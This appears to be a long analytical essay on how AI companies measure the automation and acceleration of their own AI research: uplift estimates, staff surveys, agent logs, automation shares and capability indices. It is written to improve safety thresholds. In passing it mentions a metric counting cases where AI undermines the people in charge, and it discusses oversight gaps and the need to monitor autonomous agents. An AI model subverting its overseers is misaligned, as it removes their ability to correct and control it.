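Kwa's guess depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computer chips. AI can supply much more thinking, but researchers also need chips to run experiments, and smarter AI doesn't by itself increase the supply. Some argue that better ideas and more careful experimental design let researchers learn the same from fewer or smaller experiments. Others reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at a large scale, however much thought goes into it first.

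Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They combine research computing power K and labour L in a standard formula, which for equal weights is

research effort = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers depends on how they measure computing. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period, and the companies shifted their spending towards chips. Using raw computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make the two inputs substitutes. Their estimate falls to −0.10 when they count experiments close to the size of the latest model instead. Because models grew, such experiments became more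 expensive relative to salaries, yet the companies still shifted their spending towards them, which suggests they couldn't do without them. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the two inputs strict complements.

The difference is enormous for automated research. Suppose AI multiplies research labour while computing power for experiments stays fixed. The formula then gives these increases in research effort:

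| σ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

We can't tell from the data which row is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing power was always a third of what it used for training. They also treat the ability to extrapolate from small experiments to large ones as fixed. That may hold for human researchers, but a superhuman researcher might be superhuman because it learns more from a small experiment than people do.

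Later evidence is mixed as well. In *TasteVal*, the testers made an AI researcher keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of sitting idle. It became 1.38 times as efficient in its use of computing power, while total cost rose 53 percent. That suggests thought can replace some experiments, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be chance. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that work better in training runs with more computing power. A company could hardly discover those with small experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats computing power as the only input that matters, though partly for simplicity.

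Until somebody resolves this, a company can't convert a tenfold uplift for its researchers into a speed of AI progress. The uplift could leave the pace almost unchanged or raise it to several times what it was.

### A threshold based on uplift

Despite these problems, there is a good case that uplift measures what matters for risk better than any test score does. It measures speed, which is the main danger here. A tenfold uplift across a company's research staff would clearly be important, while the importance of a 399-fold speedup on the kernels task is unclear. Uplift also has no built-in maximum at human level. Chan and colleagues want companies to track it through randomised trials and staff surveys, and to compare uplift in safety research with uplift in capabilities research. A company that found an uplift of five in capabilities research and two in safety research would have reason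 to move people and computing power into safety.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come close to defining a threshold by what happens when it is reached. In their model, AI progress begins to speed up without any growth in human labour or computing power if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on the uplift that engineers report, they estimate that the figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. A ten-point gain would multiply research productivity by about 2.4 at 9 percent per point, and by about 4 at 15 percent.

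A developer could adopt 15 percent as a threshold, and crossing it would signal something much worse than "better than an expert". But nobody confidently knows the right number. The futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a far larger gap than the one between 9 and 15 percent. The threshold would also require a separate uplift figure for each new model, and He and colleagues could not extract such figures from two years of detailed company records.

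Another difficulty is that the full effect of a new tool takes months to appear. In those records, the gain was about 1.5-fold three months after a developer first used AI and 2-fold after nine months. By then the company may have trained one or two newer models. A capability evaluation can at least take place before anyone relies on the model.

One uplift figure can also describe very different AI systems. A company's research might go 3.75 times faster because AI helps a little with everything, or because AI does 73 percent of the work almost instantly and can't do the rest at all. In the first case, researchers are still involved in every step and would probably notice if something went wrong. In the second, most of the work happens without them, so the AI needs much closer monitoring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI doing more of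 the work it already does for the same computing power and AI taking over tasks that only humans could do before. Either would raise uplift, but only taking over human tasks brings the company closer to research without people.

Uplift, the ratio of research output with AI to output without it, loses its meaning once AI does all the research. Suppose a company employs 100 human researchers but its AI does all the work. Its uplift is the AI's output divided by what those 100 people could do alone. If the company dismisses 50 of them, the denominator halves and the uplift doubles, although the AI and the speed of research have not changed.

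The company could fix the denominator at what its researchers achieved in some earlier year. The figure could then keep rising past the level of any expert. But it would compare two periods rather than the same people with and without AI, and the later period might also have more chips, better data and many more staff.

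## Company surveys and logs of AI's share of the work

A company whose researchers won't work without AI can still ask them how much it helps and examine the logs of what its AI agents did. Anthropic argues that evidence from inside AI companies is essential because public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal of such evidence in 2026, and Anthropic used some of it to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

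### A survey of 16 people

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 45 percent would both have chosen it, so the answers can't support a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

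The wording may also have encouraged low answers. At the start of the survey, staff read that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the stricter safety level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted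 the missing answer as a no.

Even if all 16 respondents had said no without prompting, their answers would have been weak evidence. If Anthropic had picked them at random, all 16 could still have said no even if about 17 percent of the staff disagreed. METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately, because developers in its 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR is especially sceptical when people who have barely used a model guess what it could do with better tools.

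METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own test results and the months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Even a perfect survey would not have answered another of METR's objections. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously. Staff could then truthfully say that the model wasn't ready to replace a researcher, even though the danger the threshold is meant to detect was already present.

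Anthropic asked a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, and 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold (METR, 2026). For Opus 4.6, a weaker model, 5 of 16 respondents first gave a higher answer, but the final count was zero. The Mythos Preview count is therefore higher than the final Opus 4.6 count but lower than the initial one. The samples are too small, and the answers too easily changed, for either comparison to mean much.

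### Estimates from 2x to 12x

Anthropic has also asked staff how much more they get done with AI, and their estimates have risen quickly. An earlier system card reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users, according to a forum thread by wunan. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was about 4x with Mythos Preview. In October, informal Slack polls averaged about 12x for the most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

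Taken literally, 12x means that a researcher does a month's work in less than two days. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR's own estimate for the company was about 2x.

Both figures could be right. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes about twice as fast. The staff's figure would then describe the tasks on which they use AI most. An average can also hide a lot of disagreement. If eight people in ten answer 5x and the other two answer 40x, the average is 12x, more than twice what most of them reported.

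Asking people how much more productive AI makes them is also ambiguous, because they could answer in terms of speed or value. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on, and a speedup on the new tasks can overstate the gain in value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore tried to measure the gain in "value" rather than in "speed".

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to state its view of the surveys. According to the post, a true 4x figure would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. If Anthropic thinks such surveys reveal little, it could reasonably leave them out of its system cards. Redwood would prefer that the company give a precise estimate with reasons, and ideally that a third party question staff and managers. That would be a clear improvement, because Anthropic can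 now publish a striking number without saying whether it believes it.

Self-reported uplift has no maximum, so a company could set a threshold at 50x, but it would have no good way to check whether an average answer of 50x was accurate.

### What researchers would give up

OpenAI instead asked respondents to weigh AI against something they know well. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported what the company's researchers would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The survey had 101 respondents, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

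These answers imply an uplift if output is proportional to headcount. If a team would do equally well with agents and 60 percent of its people as with all of its people and no agents, the agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. On the same assumption, a team that believed in a 12x uplift should be willing to give up 92 percent of its people to keep its agents. The respondents worked at different companies with different models, so the answers don't contradict each other. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people give lower estimates when asked how many colleagues they would give up to keep the agents.

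The conversion is rough. If a team is short of computing power, losing 40 percent of its people reduces its output by less than 40 percent. If output grows with the square root of headcount, for example, the implied uplift is only about 1.3. Researchers might also be reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, and the choice was hypothetical.

The answers also can't exceed 100 percent. If output is proportional to headcount, an uplift of 10 corresponds to giving up 90 percent of the team, an uplift of 100 to 99 percent, and an uplift of 1,000 to 99.9 percent. OpenAI could avoid this limit by asking how many extra people a team would need if it lost its agents. But at high uplifts, respondents would be guessing about teams far larger than any they have worked in.

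### How much of the work Claude leads

An automation share is the fraction of research work that AI does or leads. Anthropic published its version, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026, basing it on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. At level AL3, AI collaborates with people, and at AL4 it leads a task from start to finish under human supervision.

Mint reports that Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D in February and 26 percent in August. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so people and Claude were working together on most of the work Claude didn't lead.

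The increase is large, but AI's share can rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and Claude leads one of them. AI then makes small checks so easy that the team adds 34 a month, all led by Claude. Claude's share rises from 1 percent to 26 percent (35 of 134 tasks), while people still lead the same 99. Giving more weight to important tasks would reduce the problem, but somebody would have to decide which tasks were important.

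Counting code raises similar difficulties. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa calculates in a note published by METR that this increase implies an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, under each of the economic models he tried. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work. Others at METR disagree with his modelling and his conclusion.

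### What OpenAI's logs contain

OpenAI's first detailed report on its own research, the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how long agents run. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. This ratio has no maximum, but it counts eight hours an agent spends repeating a failed approach the same as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

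Agents' success rate is therefore more informative. OpenAI reported in November that, between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

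The success rate varies widely with the kind of work:

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

An overall success rate can therefore change because people delegate different tasks. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, the agents succeed 52 percent of the time. If monitoring grows to 80 percent of the tasks, the rate rises to 68 percent even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff may have changed what they delegate. Since they increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks, the agents may have improved more than reported, though sorting tasks by length partly corrects for this.

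The September analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly succeed at 30 tasks out of 100 and clearly fail at 35, the reported success rate is 30/65, or 46 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 65 percent, depending on how many of the 35 uncertain tasks succeeded. The uncertain tasks are probably not a random sample, because it is harder to tell whether a subtle piece of research succeeded than whether a program ran.

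Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such logs contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. In OpenAI's data, agents succeed half the time at tasks that take a human perhaps two or three hours, whereas METR estimated about 12 hours for the older Opus 4.6. Naam points out that real work is messier than a benchmark, which is a good reason to doubt that a model with a long time horizon can replace a researcher. But some of the gap may arise because OpenAI and METR measure human time differently. METR times contractors who are new to a task, and a job that takes them 12 hours might take someone who knows the project only four hours.

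Less formal evidence from OpenAI suggests that daily work has changed. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance has dropped and one team has stopped holding them. These changes are hard to quantify, but they reflect what people did rather than what they thought of their own productivity.

Agents still contribute little to deciding what to do. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced. Staff told OpenAI that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, while some in pre-training had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One pre-training researcher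 thought he was still better at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

### When a company's models grade their own work

Both companies use AI to assess the work in their logs because reading every log by hand would take too long. Anthropic uses its own models to rate the work for its index, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to determine whether an agent succeeded. A grader that resembles the agent may miss the same mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that appear complete can contain errors that take people a lot of work to fix. AI graders are most likely to overrate these assignments.

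Random errors alone probably don't explain the rise in Anthropic's index. If Claude had wrongly counted 10 percent of human-led tasks as its own, the index would have been about 10 percent in February even if Claude had led no tasks. It was under 1 percent, so such mistakes must have been rare then. But they could have become more common as the work changed, or if Anthropic switched to a more generous grader. Anthropic could test for this by having one model rate the records from both months.

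People from outside the company could also check a random sample of tasks. If they rated 400 tasks and found that Claude led 26 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. At 15 minutes per task, the review would take 100 hours. That would be a small expense for Anthropic, given that the median researcher at its rival OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. Outside reviewers would also guard against bias, since a company may want a high figure to impress investors or a low one to avoid new obligations.

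### A wider set of measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics because they think none is reliable alone. Besides tests, trials and staff surveys, they suggest:

| Metric | What a company would record | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | How people divide their hours between activities | 100% of their time |
| Headcount | How many researchers it employs | Zero |
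| Capital share | How much of its R&D spending goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than labour | 100% |
| High-stakes decisions | How far it uses AI to make them | AI makes all of them |
| Permission lists | What AI systems are allowed to do | Everything |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI undermines the people in charge | No maximum |

Several of these figures are meant to measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Two figures together can be more worrying than either alone. For example, if a company uses AI for more of its important decisions while people find more defects in the AI's work, it has good reason to slow down, even if its automation share is well below 100 percent.

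Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with metrics that are easier to collect, such as headcount and capital share. They recommend that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps with only industry totals made public. Outsiders could estimate some other metrics from public sources or develop time-tracking software for companies to use.

### Why the share can't define a higher threshold

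Most of the metrics in the table reach their maximum when AI does all of the work, so they cannot measure further improvement. For example, one company's AI might do all of its research about as well and as fast as the staff it replaced, while another's does all of it a thousand times faster and has ideas that no person would have had. Both companies would have an automation share of 100 percent.

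The share also reveals less than it seems to about speed on the way there. As with uplift, the work left to people limits the overall speedup. If AI's share of the original work is s, the limit is 1/(1 − s):

| AI's share of the original work | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No limit from human work |

When AI's share of the work is close to 100 percent, a one-point error in the share can double or halve the implied speedup. At 100 percent, the speed of research depends entirely on the AI and on resources such as computing power, which the share doesn't measure. The share therefore measures how far a company is from the existing threshold of replacing its whole research staff, but it can't define a higher one.

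The ratio of agent time to human time is a better measure, because it can keep rising while any people remain and it relates fairly directly to a safeguard, human review of the agents' work. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, people who did nothing but check that work would have about two and a half hours for each agent-workday. At a ratio of 100, they would have less than five minutes. A company could promise to have automatic monitoring, tested by outsiders, in place before the ratio reached 100. That threshold would carry a clear duty, and nobody would need a human baseline to tell when the company had reached it. But the ratio depends on how much the agents work, not on how good they are, so a brilliant agent that ran for an hour a day would hardly affect it.

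### Early warning

Supporters of using automation shares can reply that a measure doesn't need to work above expert level if it gives enough notice before AI gets there. Anthropic's index rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, which left plenty of room to act before it reached 100. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

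The date when AI's share of the work approaches 100 percent depends heavily on the curve used to project it. If we take the February figure as 1 percent, a straight line through the two published figures reaches 100 percent in early 2028, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through them reaches 99 percent around June 2027. On either curve, the share takes 8 to 12 months to rise from 50 to 99 percent. A developer could promise to begin work on stronger security at 50 percent and finish it before 90 percent, and an outside auditor could check whether it did. This is a strong argument for tracking the share and attaching duties to it now.

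The warning could still fail, because logs record how a company uses its AI, not everything the AI can do. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work with GPT-6 Astra after finding evidence that the model might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59 percent the following week, and that increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. A company that restricted its best agents in this way might see its automation share fall just when it had the most reason to worry about what they could do.

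## Measuring the rate of AI progress

A company can also measure how fast its models improve, regardless of who does the research. Acceleration is the ratio of the current rate of AI progress to the rate in a chosen earlier period. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold based on acceleration.

The main advantage of measuring the rate of AI progress is that it doesn't require an expert who can match the AI on every task. If a new model beats the last one across hundreds of tests, it has improved, whatever the best human would have scored. Measuring the rate can also reveal a speed-up that happens before AI replaces any researchers. METR (2026) found this possibility missing from Anthropic's February case.

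Most importantly, the rate of AI progress tracks the danger of being outpaced. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the acceleration of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

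### From many benchmarks to one score

The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. This is the item response curve again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and an α of 0.15, a model at 140 scores 50 percent, one at 150 scores 82 percent and one at 160 scores 95 percent.

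No model has been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Shared benchmarks make up for the missing scores. If an old model was tested on benchmarks A and B and a new one on B and C, their results on B place both models on one scale. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that best predict all the scores together.

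The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI defines it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months later, at 150.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to build an internal version of its index, the AECI. According to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The internal and external results overlap little, so a score of 160 on one index doesn't mean the same as 160 on the other. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports being told that Anthropic had also anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. If the mistake only shifted or stretched the whole scale, it changed every rate by the same factor and left the acceleration unchanged.

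### From scores to an acceleration

To find the rate, an analyst plots the score of each record-setting model against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is the rate in points per year, and

acceleration = slope in the later period / slope in the earlier period

Ho and colleagues used a program to choose the date at which the slope changed, and the result was April 2024. On their original scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 units a year after it, an acceleration by a factor of 1.95. Epoch AI puts the faster pace at about 14 to 15 ECI points a year.

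Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures. The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests all showed it clearly, but an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML did not. For the first three, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. However, several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted well, so it is unclear whether progress switched to a faster but steady pace in 2024 or has been accelerating ever since. A threshold meant to detect runaway improvement has to distinguish these two cases.

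Anthropic has reported on its own acceleration in its system cards. The table's finding for Opus 5 comes from Anthropic, and its figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from thezvi's reporting.

| System card (2026) | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 1.86x or 4.28x, depending on where the faster period starts |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April | Close to the old trend |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Below the threshold for dramatic acceleration |
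| Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5x |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, October | About 1.7x |

The two April figures come from the same data. If the faster period starts with Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and if it starts with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher figure depends on two models that came out two months apart, and it would have been about 2.9x if Anthropic had dated Mythos Preview a month later. The lower figures in the autumn probably don't mean that progress had slowed, since Anthropic had more models and a longer period to measure by then.

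The baseline slope was also uncertain. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, whose system card gave the slope up to Opus 4.6 as 13.6 points a year instead of 15.7. If nothing else changed, the ratio would rise from 1.86x to 2.1x, above Anthropic's threshold of two.

### The delay

An index has risen by 15 points a year for a long time, let us say, and the pace suddenly doubles to 30. Individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the new slope is that scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the release dates from their average:

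standard error = 2 / √Σ(t − average t)²

With three models spread evenly over three months, the distances are −1/8, 0 and 1/8 of a year, and the standard error is about 11 points a year. The increase of 15 points a year is only 1.3 times the standard error. A company whose pace hadn't changed would measure 30 points a year or more about one time in eleven, and a company whose pace had doubled would measure less than 30 half the time. With six models over six months, the standard error falls to about 5 and the company can be fairly sure that the pace has risen, but by then its models have gained 15 points, as much as they used to gain in a year.

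At ten times the old pace, those 15 points take about five weeks. The change would be obvious if the company could measure three models in that time, because the pace would have risen by 135 points a year, with a standard error of 28. But few companies finish three models in five weeks, so most would have to test unfinished models during training. More frequent testing limits how many points the models gain before the company notices, but it can't give the company more time to respond.

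Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months, which is faster than in the calculation above. It detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner, presumably because detection in either case depends on new models being released.

The method is fast because it reports an acceleration as soon as the measured ratio passes a set value, however uncertain the ratio is. In simulations without any acceleration, it still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. If a real doubling happened in one period out of ten and the method always detected it, about three in four of the reported accelerations would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation, and it would be a poor trigger for a step as drastic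 as halting development.

More frequent releases can also look like acceleration, as Epoch AI points out. A company's best public score stays flat between releases while its unreleased models improve. If those models improve by 15 points a year and the company releases one every six months, its public score is on average almost 4 points behind its current work. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average lag to less than 1 point, so the public score gains about 3 points even though research is no faster. Epoch AI corrected for this by interpolating between releases and reached the same conclusions.

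### The base period as a human baseline

Because of the break in 2024, the size of a measured speedup depends on the base period. A company that has doubled its pace since late 2025 has almost quadrupled it compared with the years before April 2024. OpenAI's threshold requires five times the pace of 2024, but the pace changed during that year. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, five times the slope before the break is 1.8 units a year, and five times the slope after it is 3.4.

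METR, which estimated an acceleration of 1.9x at Anthropic, warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. Thomas adds in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more with the choice of method than its confidence interval suggests.

Anthropic's February policy used "2018 – 2024 AI progress" as its base. People did nearly all the research in those years, so that progress is a human baseline for a whole field instead of a single task. Its advantage over the baselines in METR's task suites is that nobody has to collect it again as AI improves.

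Nobody can repeat the research of 2018 to 2024 under new conditions. Researchers then had fewer colleagues and less computing power than today's, so a fair comparison requires knowing how fast today's researchers would progress without AI. Anthropic's current wording includes this baseline as the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. Anthropic has to estimate that rate because nearly all of its researchers now use AI. METR's trial lost its control group for much the same reason.

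### What a point on the index means

Doubling a rate also means different things on different scales. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At a steady 15 points a year, a time horizon of 1 hour grows to 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. The yearly gain in hours rises eightfold, from 7 to 56, while the yearly gain on the index stays the same.

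How much the rate of progress has increased depends on the scale used to measure it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. The yearly multiple has more than tripled, but the number of doublings per year has only roughly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.3. A threshold of "double the rate" must therefore specify the scale, and nobody has shown which scale best matches the danger.

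The tests that make up the index also saturate. On the benchmark with difficulty 140, going from capability 140 to 150 raises the score by 32 percentage points, but going from capability 160 to 170 raises it by less than 4. METR's time horizons have the same weakness near the top of the scale, so Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, could not tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

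Newer and harder benchmarks can extend the index, but Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates their difficulty at first, because few models do well on them yet. The strongest models' scores depend most on these benchmarks, and the estimate of the current rate of progress depends most on those scores.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured rate. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which would make it more relevant to AI research. But a company can also raise its measured rate by concentrating on the skills that its own index weights most heavily.

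Most benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI notes that the three measures with clear acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. However, it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models for comparison.

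The gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI also affects the index. From GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score, he calculates that the model should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about four hours. In July, OpenAI's agents reached that rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, progress on the index will overstate progress in real research.

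The index can also understate progress in AI research. The 1.5 points between Anthropic's Model 2 and Claude Mythos 5 amount to only about a month of progress. But thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and left out many general skills. A company could make a model much better at AI research in this way and hardly change its measured rate of progress.

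### Whose progress, and which models

A company's rate of progress can also differ from the field's. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. But Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a chart by Naam on which the model is not far off the ECI trend. The chart converts Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, so it isn't an independent measurement, but it compares the model with a trend that includes the best models from every company. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have just caught up. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, because a company can learn from what others have released.

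Outsiders also see progress late or not at all. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Thezvi thinks that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

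If a company stopped releasing models, its public rate would fall to zero while its internal rate could keep rising. A threshold based on rates therefore needs internal data, and preferably an outside reviewer with access to the data. McCandlish argues for outside reviewers on this basis, but he also defends Anthropic's decision to redact much of METR's report, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

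### What caused the acceleration

Attribution means estimating how much of an acceleration was caused by AI rather than by computing power, staff, data or chance. The 2024 acceleration was 1.95x, almost a doubling, but people caused it by working out how to train reasoning models. Anthropic's threshold avoids false alarms like this one by requiring that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling.

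Mythos Preview's gains had several possible explanations. Todd suggests that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger. An increase of that size would bring forward gains that otherwise come later, and the company couldn't repeat it with every model. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

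A company can try to predict AI's contribution from uplift instead, but people disagree about how much a given uplift speeds up progress. Todd thinks that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the speed of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that estimate implies that an uplift of about 6x would double it. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, or about 40x. The 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October would be more than enough by the first estimate and far too little by the second.

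The share of progress that comes from better algorithms is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability grows by 0.55 units a year, and that algorithms alone would add 0.3 units a year if computing power stayed constant. If AI doubled only the algorithmic part, total progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. To double total progress, AI would have to make the algorithmic part 2.8 times as fast. But their estimates for algorithms range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the required speed-up could be from 2.1 to 6.5 times.

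### Rate and level

Haiku 5.5 is a small model for quick, repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that a pre-release version completed 3.3 percent of a set of multi-stage cyber challenges, while Opus 5.5 completed 67.6 percent. Yet Haiku 5.5's system card gives a higher figure for the acceleration of AI progress than Opus 5.5's does. The figure describes Anthropic's recent models as a group, so it can't be used to tell which one needs stronger safeguards.

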